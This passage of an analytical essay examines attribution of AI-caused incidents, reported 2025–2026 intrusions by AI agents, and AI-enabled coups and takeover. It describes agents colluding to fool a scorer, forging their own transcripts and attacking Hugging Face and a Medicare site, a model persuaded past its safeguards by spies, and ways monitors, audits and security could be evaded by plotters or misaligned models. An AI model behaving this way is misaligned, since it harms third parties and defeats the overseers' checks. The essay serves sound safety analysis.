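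The China game is more worrying. The evidence that China had poisoned Chicago's water was weak, but participants seem to have doubted it less because China was also blockading Taiwan. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. Their inference was reasonable, since the attack helped China by distracting the United States. But an AI agent could happen to escape during a crisis over Taiwan, or terrorists could choose to attack then. American officials would be most inclined to blame China during such a crisis, when a mistake would also be most dangerous.

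Most participants in the CSIS games said that the attacker's intent didn't matter, whereas participants in the RAND exercise wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. They may have differed because they had different suspects to consider. The CSIS participants mostly had to ask how much harm a hostile state had intended, while the RAND participants also had to consider the possibility that no state had intended any harm.

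### False alarms between states

Even a government that knows who attacked it may have trouble convincing others. The Council on Foreign Relations describes public attribution as both a political and a technical challenge. Participants in the Russia game had the same concern, and one asked how they could justify the use of force to allies without firm evidence.

An AI system can also cause a false accusation without attacking anyone. According to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a CNN report, this nearly led to a clash in spring 2026. An analyst with US special operations forces used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN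 relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, the senior analyst's check prevented an armed confrontation.

### The US–China incident channel

In all four RAND runs, participants wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent, set up before a crisis. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up something similar. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The governments also announced a separate series of meetings on the risks and benefits of AI.

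The announcements don't define an incident, but experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several possibilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A channel covering both would be useful before anyone knew whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

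In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed some of the questions the governments still had to settle, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report it, and what happens if it doesn't. By mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

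China's commerce ministry announced that the dialogue held its first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next session in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session took place or whether the incident channel is working yet.

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI afterward but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two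 militaries have separate groups for crisis communication and for preventing unsafe encounters, and both groups met in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

A working line between the two governments wouldn't settle who was responsible. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either the US or China knows how it would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. A guilty government would deny responsibility just as an innocent one would, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. Server logs, the agents' original instructions or an offer to shut down the infected machines would be more convincing, because a guilty government would find them harder to provide.

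A record of honest reports about smaller incidents would also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first emergency.

### How to test whether early attribution helps

Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again and may let participants attribute the attack quickly. That would show how participants respond to an early attribution, but a proper test would also need to give some groups a wrong one, because investigators in a hurry make mistakes. The organisers could vary the true culprit, then randomly give each group a correct attribution, a wrong attribution or none. They would have to agree on how to score each decision before the first run.

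They could then work out how reliable an early attribution has to be. If a correct attribution raises a group's average score by 5 and a wrong one lowers it by 50, early attribution helps only when investigators are right more than about 91% of the time.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing exercises. Each group makes a joint decision, so RAND's four runs provide only four observations, however many people took part. Suppose early attribution raises the share of groups that choose a suitable response from 50% to 80%. The organisers would need nearly 40 groups with early attribution and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. It would be cheaper to have individuals write down their choices before any discussion, but this would leave out the arguments that shape a real committee's decision.

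Governments could also collect evidence from real incidents. Officials would record which response they preferred and how likely they thought each suspect was to be responsible, both at the start and after investigators had identified the attacker. If they nearly always chose containment at the start and still thought it right afterwards, faster attribution would have made little difference, and the money for it might do more good if spent on off switches and backup systems.

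## Intrusions by AI agents in 2025 and 2026, with and without human direction

Real incidents already provide a little of that evidence. Since 2025, AI agents have broken into computer systems under the direction of spies and thieves, and also during tests and research tasks, when nobody had told them to attack a real organisation. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face did without knowing the attacker

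Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that a system of AI agents carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys) that the company's services use. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

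It closed the flaw that had let the agents in, removed them from its machines, rebuilt those machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also hired outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens, and none of these steps required knowing who the attacker was.

Hugging Face speculated that the attacker had either got around a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model that had none. Both guesses were wrong, since the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them with some safeguards switched off. The press made a similar assumption. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to "the attacker's agents", as if somebody had sent them. Hugging Face's list of suspects omitted the real source, as Young and Leveson had warned could happen, but its defence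 still worked because it didn't depend on the list.

Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse its record of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards against human misuse blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

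### How the two companies found the source

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's research network on 19 July that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service.

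Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It also told OpenAI that Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that it called even more capable.

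The two companies matched their records a week after the attack, which solved the tracing problem that Chocron and colleagues describe. They might have done so on 17 July, when they first spoke, if Hugging Face had found the server name by then and either side had thought to compare records.

Once OpenAI knew, it could switch the agents off, which Hugging Face couldn't do. It had already begun stopping the tests because of the activity on its own network. It now blocked them completely and cut the test machines off from the internet. By 23 July it had shut down the work using that family of research models and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

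A narrower response might have failed, because removing one group of intruders doesn't help much if the next group can use what they left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI had given its agents hacking exercises in which they had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove success. The first explanation of the attack was that the agents were trying to get the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for anything that would help them pass.

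Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later reached a different conclusion. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which both organisations published, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared software service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each attempt and reject flags obtained by cheating. They hoped that Hugging Face held details of other test runs that might show them how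 to get past this check.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check that some 700 agents were trying to get around when they joined an attack on another company.

No person directed the agents, but some of them acted as organisers. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of the 533 agents using the board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% soon joined it. Redwood Research reports that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. In Shah and colleagues' terms, that makes the attack look more like misalignment than a mistake.

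How to prevent such intrusions depends on the agents' goal. If the agents had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have removed most of the incentive by keeping answers off any site they might reach. But agents trying to fool a scorer may attack anyone who seems to know how it works, so OpenAI would have to remove impossible exercises and train its models not to cheat.

Investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning, an advantage they rarely have with human suspects. However, the agents had been studying how to forge their own records, again to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some falsified actions. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to review the material, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information. They state that, except where they say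 otherwise, the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions.

The researchers' timeline indicates that the attack was probably already winding down when Hugging Face detected it. The agents' activity peaked on 11 July. By the next morning, the agents had learned little about the scorer and many test runs had ended, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Hugging Face dates its detection to the week of 13 July. Replacing the credentials was still worthwhile, because later agents could have found and reused them.

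OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After another alert in late June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company discovered that agents had taken control of the shared software service, and it restarted its hacking exercises two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

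Hugging Face's tone changed once it knew that OpenAI's models were behind the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. It wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### Victims who noticed nothing

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending encountered access controls on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent worked around the controls, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent reached only aggregate statistics and the names of internal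 files.

The Australian government didn't notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September. Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*, a Turkish-language report, dates the breach to 18 June, 12 weeks before the warning. It says OpenAI sent the warning to a general email address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site.

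Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York later that month. He said investigators believed at that stage that the agent had seen no personal information, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. He had also expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Australia's cyber intelligence agency is leading an investigation that will also examine why government systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Investigators are checking whether the agent interacted with three other public systems, and Albanese announced a task force led by his office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

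OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, another developer of advanced models, to review 141,006 test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing exercises much like OpenAI's. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

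Three models broke into real systems, and each reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of customer or business data, and it kept going after recognising that the company was probably real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software, which ran on 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company it had never heard of. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
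- A research model broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is fair for the research model, which acted on a false belief and stopped once it realized its mistake. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued even though its belief was correct, and Anthropic has an interest in the milder description.

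The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

### Intrusions that people directed

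In November 2025, Anthropic reported a deliberate campaign in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. A group that the company confidently linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, perhaps four to six times per target, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic spotted the activity in September 2025 and, over about ten days, banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

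Criminals have worked in a similar way. In spring 2026, investigators from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, examined a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The attacker, who seemed to be after money, planned and ran it with an AI coding tool from a hijacked cloud account. The agents handled the scanning and fixed their own technical problems. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes the case and reports that Google had not yet seen criminals or spies run a fully automated attack on real targets.

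In November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent that it had found on a server left exposed by its operator. The system studies newly released security fixes, works out which flaw each one repairs and launches attacks without a person operating it. The server also held data stolen from victims. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* mentions comments written in Russian and an apparent interest in French media and education websites as clues to the operator, though neither identifies anybody. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that Google named neither the operator nor the victims, and didn't establish that any particular automated attack had produced the stolen data.

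Google and Hugging Face both describe attacks as autonomous, but the attacks differ in whether a person intended them. A person built exploit_agent to break into websites, and a comment in its settings describes it as a pilot for automatic exploitation. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | Who set the goal | What the agents decided | What the victim did before knowing the source | How the source came to light | What followed |
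|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, as a hacking exercise | To cheat, whom to attack and how | Removed the agents, replaced credentials, told law enforcement | The companies compared records on 20 July | OpenAI shut down the models; METR and Redwood Research investigated |
| Medicare website, June 2026 | OpenAI, as a research question | To get round access controls | Nothing, because it hadn't noticed | OpenAI's review in August | Notice on 10 September, an investigation, a complaint by the prime minister |
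| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Anthropic and its partner, as hacking exercises | Which real systems to attack and how | Nothing, in the two cases where Anthropic reached the victim | Anthropic's review in July | Notice on 27 July, a pause in testing, changes to security |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Most steps between human approvals | Anthropic named no victims | Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025 | Banned accounts, warnings to victims, contact with authorities |
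| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | An unidentified operator | Which flaws to exploit, and how | Google named no victims | Google found the server but not the operator's name | A public warning |

### What the actor changed

The methods varied much less than the motives. Google wrote that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen credentials and out-of-date systems. OpenAI's agents used credentials left exposed on the internet, though they also found new flaws. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic openings. An organisation that fixes these weaknesses is better protected against all of these intruders, as one would expect from Ngo's argument.

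In both of Anthropic's reports, a model attacked real organisations partly because it had a false belief about what it was doing. The spies in 2025 persuaded Claude that it was working for a security firm and testing a client's defences. In 2026, Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that its targets were simulated. A model that checked whether its targets were real, and stopped if they were, would have frustrated the spies and spared Anthropic's accidental victims. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. That may be true, but the spies used a released model and got past the safeguards it had then.

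Knowing the source mattered most for working out who could end the attack. OpenAI controlled every copy of its agents, so once responders found the source, the agents could be shut down. The Chinese group used accounts that Anthropic could close, but the group could presumably open new ones or switch to another company's model. exploit_agent was connected to several models, some of which ran locally, where no outside company could cut them off. Attribution was therefore useful for stopping the harm as well as for deterrence and blame, but it was much more useful when the agents belonged to a company willing to shut them down.

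The companies also warned their victims, which spies and thieves don't do. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took weeks to tell the Australian government after finding out. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked in April heard about it in July. Several of these victims had noticed nothing, so they depended entirely on the developer to look for the intrusion and disclose it.

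Governments reacted to more than the damage. In 2023, a hacker stole millions of customer records from the Australian lender Latitude, including 7.9 million driver's licence numbers. The Medicare breach exposed no patient records, as far as anyone has found, yet it led the prime minister to confront the head of a foreign company, OpenAI. The late warning clearly angered him, and a breach of a government website is more sensitive than one at a lender. If the attacker had been a person abroad, he would have had to complain to another government or leave the matter to the police. Here he could contact OpenAI directly, whatever a court might decide about its liability.

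These comparisons rest on a handful of cases that differ in many ways besides the actor. A company that was already using AI to detect intrusions is not a typical victim, and a file of health statistics is worth much less to a spy than a bank's secrets. Most of the accounts come from the companies whose models carried out the attacks, or from security firms with services to sell. The cases can't show whether people or misaligned systems cause more intrusions, because spies try to stay hidden while some developers search their own records and publish what they find. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 covers only tests that could have reached the internet, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic's models behave in ordinary use.

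### Reporting rogue agents

According to the published accounts, none of these cases involved a shared scheme for reporting rogue agents. Each company decided whom to tell, when and how, and as a result a warning to the Australian government went to a general inbox. The planned US–China incident channel wouldn't fill this gap by itself, because it would link governments, not companies.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that is the closest thing to a common record of both kinds of intrusion. It has an entry on Anthropic's tests, and another entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), covers the human attackers that Google described in September. The monitor relies on AI summaries of news articles, so it can't include incidents that nobody has made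 public, and it would have missed the Medicare breach for three months.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations whenever AI agents misbehave seriously. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. It also wants to know whether the agents deceived people or worked together, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower inquiry to release basic facts earlier.

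These questions only make sense once somebody knows that the agents acted without human direction, and a victim can't know that on the first day. A useful scheme would have to start with what Hugging Face had on 16 July: a list of what the intruders had reached, the credentials they had taken, and the servers and accounts they had used. Every large AI developer could then search its logs for a match. A developer that found one could shut down its agents or close a customer's account, and investigators could work out afterwards whether anyone had intended the attack.

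## Seizure of power by people and by AI systems

After each of the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, companies could still shut models down, and governments could still complain and investigate. A successful seizure of power might leave nobody able to do these things, because whoever controls a state also controls its police, courts and regulators. Ngo would oppose any misaligned coalition, whether or not a person leads it. That may be sensible before a seizure of power, but people living under the new regime could still care a great deal about who or what leads it.

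### Routes to power

*AI-enabled coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The authors think the most likely plotters are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

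Today even a dictator needs other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak a plan to the press. A plot may need few active helpers (60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967), but the rest of the army has to stand aside. AI could make most of this cooperation unnecessary. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that openly obey him, and soldiers with armed drones and robots. He could also keep the most capable models for himself, which would let him plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop him.

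The loyalty can also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next model serve him while appearing to serve customers. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, until some version reached the army or the civil service. Unlike a model with a backdoor, a secretly loyal model would pursue his interests flexibly, including in situations he hadn't foreseen. *AI-enabled coups* describes such models as closely analogous to deceptively aligned models, whose deception nobody intended.

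Davidson has said the routes in the report apply almost unchanged to a takeover by misaligned AI. The table applies this claim to five of them.

| Route | A person seizes power | An AI system seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | A company head has it built into future models | A model builds its own goal into future models |
| Hacking | A small group uses the best hacking model against military systems | The model attacks them on its own account |
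| Hidden capabilities | A leader conceals how good his models are | A model does badly in tests on purpose |
| Open obedience | A head of state has official AI systems put his orders first | No direct equivalent |
| Weakening a democracy from within | An elected leader uses AI advice to remove checks on his power | A model advises a leader who comes to depend on it |

The claim holds up well for the covert routes but is weaker for the last two, because they depend on an office that an AI system doesn't hold. A president can argue that the army's AI systems should obey him as commander-in-chief. A misaligned system would need a human to make that argument for it, at least at first.

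In some takeovers, power would pass from people to AI systems, or the reverse. People might stage a coup with AI systems that they wrongly believe to be aligned, and rule until the systems take power from them. *AI-enabled coups* also mentions, without judging how plausible it is, that someone might release a power-seeking system that later gives that person what it has gained.

### Safeguards in the hands of the plotter

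Davidson lists four safeguards that help against both kinds of takeover: audits for hidden loyalties, openness about capabilities, monitoring and information security. A company's managers normally run all four. They have good reason to catch a misaligned model, because it threatens them too, but a manager planning a coup has a motive to undermine the safeguards.

An alignment audit looks for objectives that a model conceals. *AI-enabled coups* cites an experiment in which auditors with access to the training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A company head who has planted a hidden loyalty in a model could therefore defeat an outside audit by withholding the training data on grounds of commercial secrecy or national security. If the auditors are his own employees, or AI systems that already serve him, he may not need to give a reason.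 The audit still works if independent auditors have a right to the data and code that he can't withdraw, and the skill to use it. Auditors with that skill are harder to find when one company is far ahead of everyone else.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she thinks such audits help but could shift the chance of seizing power from one actor to another without reducing the overall chance. For example, an audit that clears a model of secret loyalty to its maker might make an army readier to deploy it, which would suit a president whom the model openly obeys.

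Openness has a similar weakness, because the company's leaders write the disclosures. When *AI-enabled coups* was published, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. Outside testers can examine a model themselves instead of relying on a dishonest disclosure, but they have more trouble if the model deliberately underperforms, whether because whoever controls it told it to or for its own reasons.

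Preparations for a coup can look like routine work, so people who monitor a model's use might notice a pattern only over many sessions. Monitoring can still stop a plotter who needs a lot of help from the model, but it is little use in a military system, where obeying a single order it should have refused may be enough for a coup. Company heads could also demand unmonitored access, perhaps by saying that monitoring slows them down. A misaligned model would need its AI monitor to collude with it, but in most companies the chief executive already has authority over the reviewers.

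Information security does better, provided that it divides control among people. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that different teams run different stages of a model's development, that several people review all the code, and that nobody can use a model without safeguards on their own authority. Developers can also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store it in several places, so that a later check reveals any tampering. (The fingerprint doesn't help if someone planted the loyalty during training, since it then certifies the compromised model.)

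Dividing control among several people helps prevent a takeover because any one of them can refuse to take part. If a secret change needs the consent of four employees, and each has an independent one in ten chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is one in 10,000. If the chief executive replaces three of them with AI systems that obey him, the chance rises to one in ten. It rises by the same amount if a misaligned model is seeking the change and copies of it fill those three posts. The real chance of all four employees agreeing is higher than one in 10,000, because executives choose their employees and can dismiss those who refuse. Keeping people in several of the posts still protects against takeovers by people and by AI systems, and it weakens more slowly than the other safeguards when the person in charge is the plotter.

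Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They reply that a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. This is somewhat optimistic about governments, which may have emergency powers over companies. They also reply that many leaders are opportunists who would seize power only if the means happened to be within reach. This reply seems stronger, because a safeguard can deter an opportunist just by making it inconvenient to seize power.

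Another remedy, which Hadshar favoured in the interview with Qureshi, is to make sure that legislators, judges and investigative journalists have access to the best AI systems, as well as the executive. This helps a good deal against an ambitious president, but it could backfire if the threat is a misaligned model, which would then be advising the president's opponents too. To protect against both, the other branches of government would need systems from independent developers, much as *AI-enabled coups* recommends for the military.

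### Would a human ruler be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) discusses what happens after power has changed hands. He calls the paper a rough research note meant to start a discussion, and says he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

He first compares how well people and AI systems meet human moral standards. People fall well short, whereas he found the models of early 2025 nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people. He thinks this difference comes from what each was rewarded for. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still get away with a lot of selfish behaviour. Developers try to reward models only for good behaviour, and they can watch a model, including some of its thinking, far more closely than a society watches its members.

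He also gives the main reason to doubt this. Models increasingly learn in automated environments, where software scores them on whether they finish a task. That rewards drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI system with mostly those drives might use its power for something that people would find almost worthless. Davidson expects such a system to keep some kindness from the rest of its training, and suggests training AI programmers in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, so that they learn more kindness. The attack on Hugging Face a year later supports his concern more than his expectation of kindness, since many of the agents joined it despite recognising that it was unethical.

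### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

So far the comparison is between an average person and an average AI system, but the ones that seize a country are unusual. Davidson expects a human usurper to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). He expects some to be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI system. But a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people, so some might behave better once they felt secure.

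A takeover by an AI system suggests that alignment failed. People also know much less about the values of future AI systems than about those of other people, so the AI systems' values could more easily be terrible. Davidson first pictures this as two bell curves of how good a ruler's values are, one for people and one for AI systems, with a line marking how bad those values must be before the ruler seizes power. The AI curve has a better average but is wider, and the AI systems beyond the line have worse values on average than the people beyond it.

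He then qualifies this picture, saying that whether someone seizes power depends more on their restraint, meaning their respect for laws and other people's freedom, than on what they would do with the power. An AI system could want people to flourish and still take over because it thinks it would do a better job. A takeover would then show that developers failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence about the rest of its values.

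How much less is crucial, as an invented example shows. Give the average person's values a score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Expect future AI systems to score 1, but with a standard deviation of 3 because so little is known about them. Assume that only the least restrained 2.3% of either kind would seize power, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between restraint and good values. With bell-shaped distributions, the expected score of those who take over is

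$$\text{people: } -2.37\rho, \qquad \text{AI systems: } 1 - 7.12\rho.$$

| Correlation between restraint and good values | Human usurper | AI usurper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| 0.3 | −0.71 | −1.14 |
| 0.5 | −1.19 | −2.56 |

If the correlation is the same for people and the AI system, the AI system is the better ruler only if the correlation is below about 0.21. But the two may differ, and if the dark triad argument is right, the correlation could be fairly high for people. If it is 0.5 for people, the AI system is the better ruler as long as its own correlation is below about 0.31.

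Davidson has two more reasons for his view. He doubts that an AI system would care about anything truly alien, since he thinks people and AI systems both learn concepts that match the world's natural divisions. He also expects that an AI system clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous blunders in handling threats and commitments. He admits that this gives the AI system an advantage over a foolish dictator but not over one who takes good AI advice.

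### The objections

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also appeared, mostly disputed the idea that an AI system that seized power would keep the values its developers wanted. One argued that an AI system that has taken over is plainly not aligned, so its goals could be almost anything. Models trained by reward often learn a goal that just happened to match the intended one during training. In one case, a model meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

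Another reader answered that this shows AI systems pursuing a wrong goal, which isn't the same as an alien one, since identifying rulers is an understandable goal. The critic conceded the point but still expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder for people to understand, though he knew of no strong evidence for this. But a goal people understand can still be disastrous. For example, life would be dreadful under a government that cared only about high test scores.

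A related but more fundamental objection is that a capable system that wants power will behave well in training whatever its real goals, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. Good conduct would then be no evidence of good values, and rewarding it wouldn't select for them. If so, the AI average of 1 in the example has little support. The objection matters less for systems that can't yet plan so far ahead, and some of their kindness might last as they become more capable, though nobody knows how much.

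A reader posting as evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. evhub said the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be. The objection is convincing, since an AI takeover is evidence that alignment was hard. Another comment partly offsets it. People who work on alignment mainly affect the cases where it narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails, and a system whose alignment narrowly fails is more likely to have kept some human values.

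Extinction was the other main concern. One critic argued that hardly any competent person wants to wipe out humanity, while many of the goals an AI system might have could lead to it. A defender of Davidson's view replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed other people, but a ruler who could replace anyone with AI systems might kill nearly everybody. The critic thought even that would be much better than extinction, since the survivors' descendants could eventually recover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* cautions that a misaligned takeover need not cause extinction either, though it would still take power away from people and probably make the future much less good.

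Several readers also expected a human tyranny to be easier to escape, because tyrants age, change their minds and usually want something from other people. Davidson answered that a tyrant would ask a superhuman AI system how to secure his power. That removes some of the advantage, though perhaps not all, because a tyrant who wants admiration has a reason to keep other people around.

### The victims' point of view

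The new ruler's values hardly matter to someone the ruler kills. In 2024 a software developer who posts as YonatanK argued on LessWrong that controlled AI is as lethal to the average human as misaligned AI. He worries that small groups may use AI to kill most other people once they no longer need those people's labour. The AI wouldn't have to be generally intelligent, only good enough to do the killing and to support the few who remained.

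He compares misalignment to the fear that the first atomic bomb test would set fire to the atmosphere. In this comparison, successful alignment is a bomb that works as intended, and most people are in the city it hits. He thinks people accept the risk of misalignment because they expect to share the benefits if all goes well, and that most of them are wrong to expect this.

*Populectomy.ai*, YonatanK's longer version of the argument, explains why the danger would be new. Killing a large number of people has always taken many willing helpers, who don't want to be killed, so cooperation has usually been the better choice. AI could remove the need for helpers. *AI-enabled coups* starts from the same observation about dictators. But no longer needing allies doesn't by itself give a ruler a motive for mass murder. YonatanK finds the motive in rivalry and in the burden of a large population whose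 work has no value. This seems the weakest step in the argument, since a ruler with abundant resources could often disarm rivals more easily than kill them.

One early reply was that the danger of people misusing AI is no argument against the danger of AI acting on its own. YonatanK agreed, and said he had meant that the two risks add up. Let $m$ be the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, $h$ the chance that people use AI for mass killing if it doesn't, and $f$ the fraction they would kill. An average person's chance of dying is

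$$m + (1-m)hf.$$

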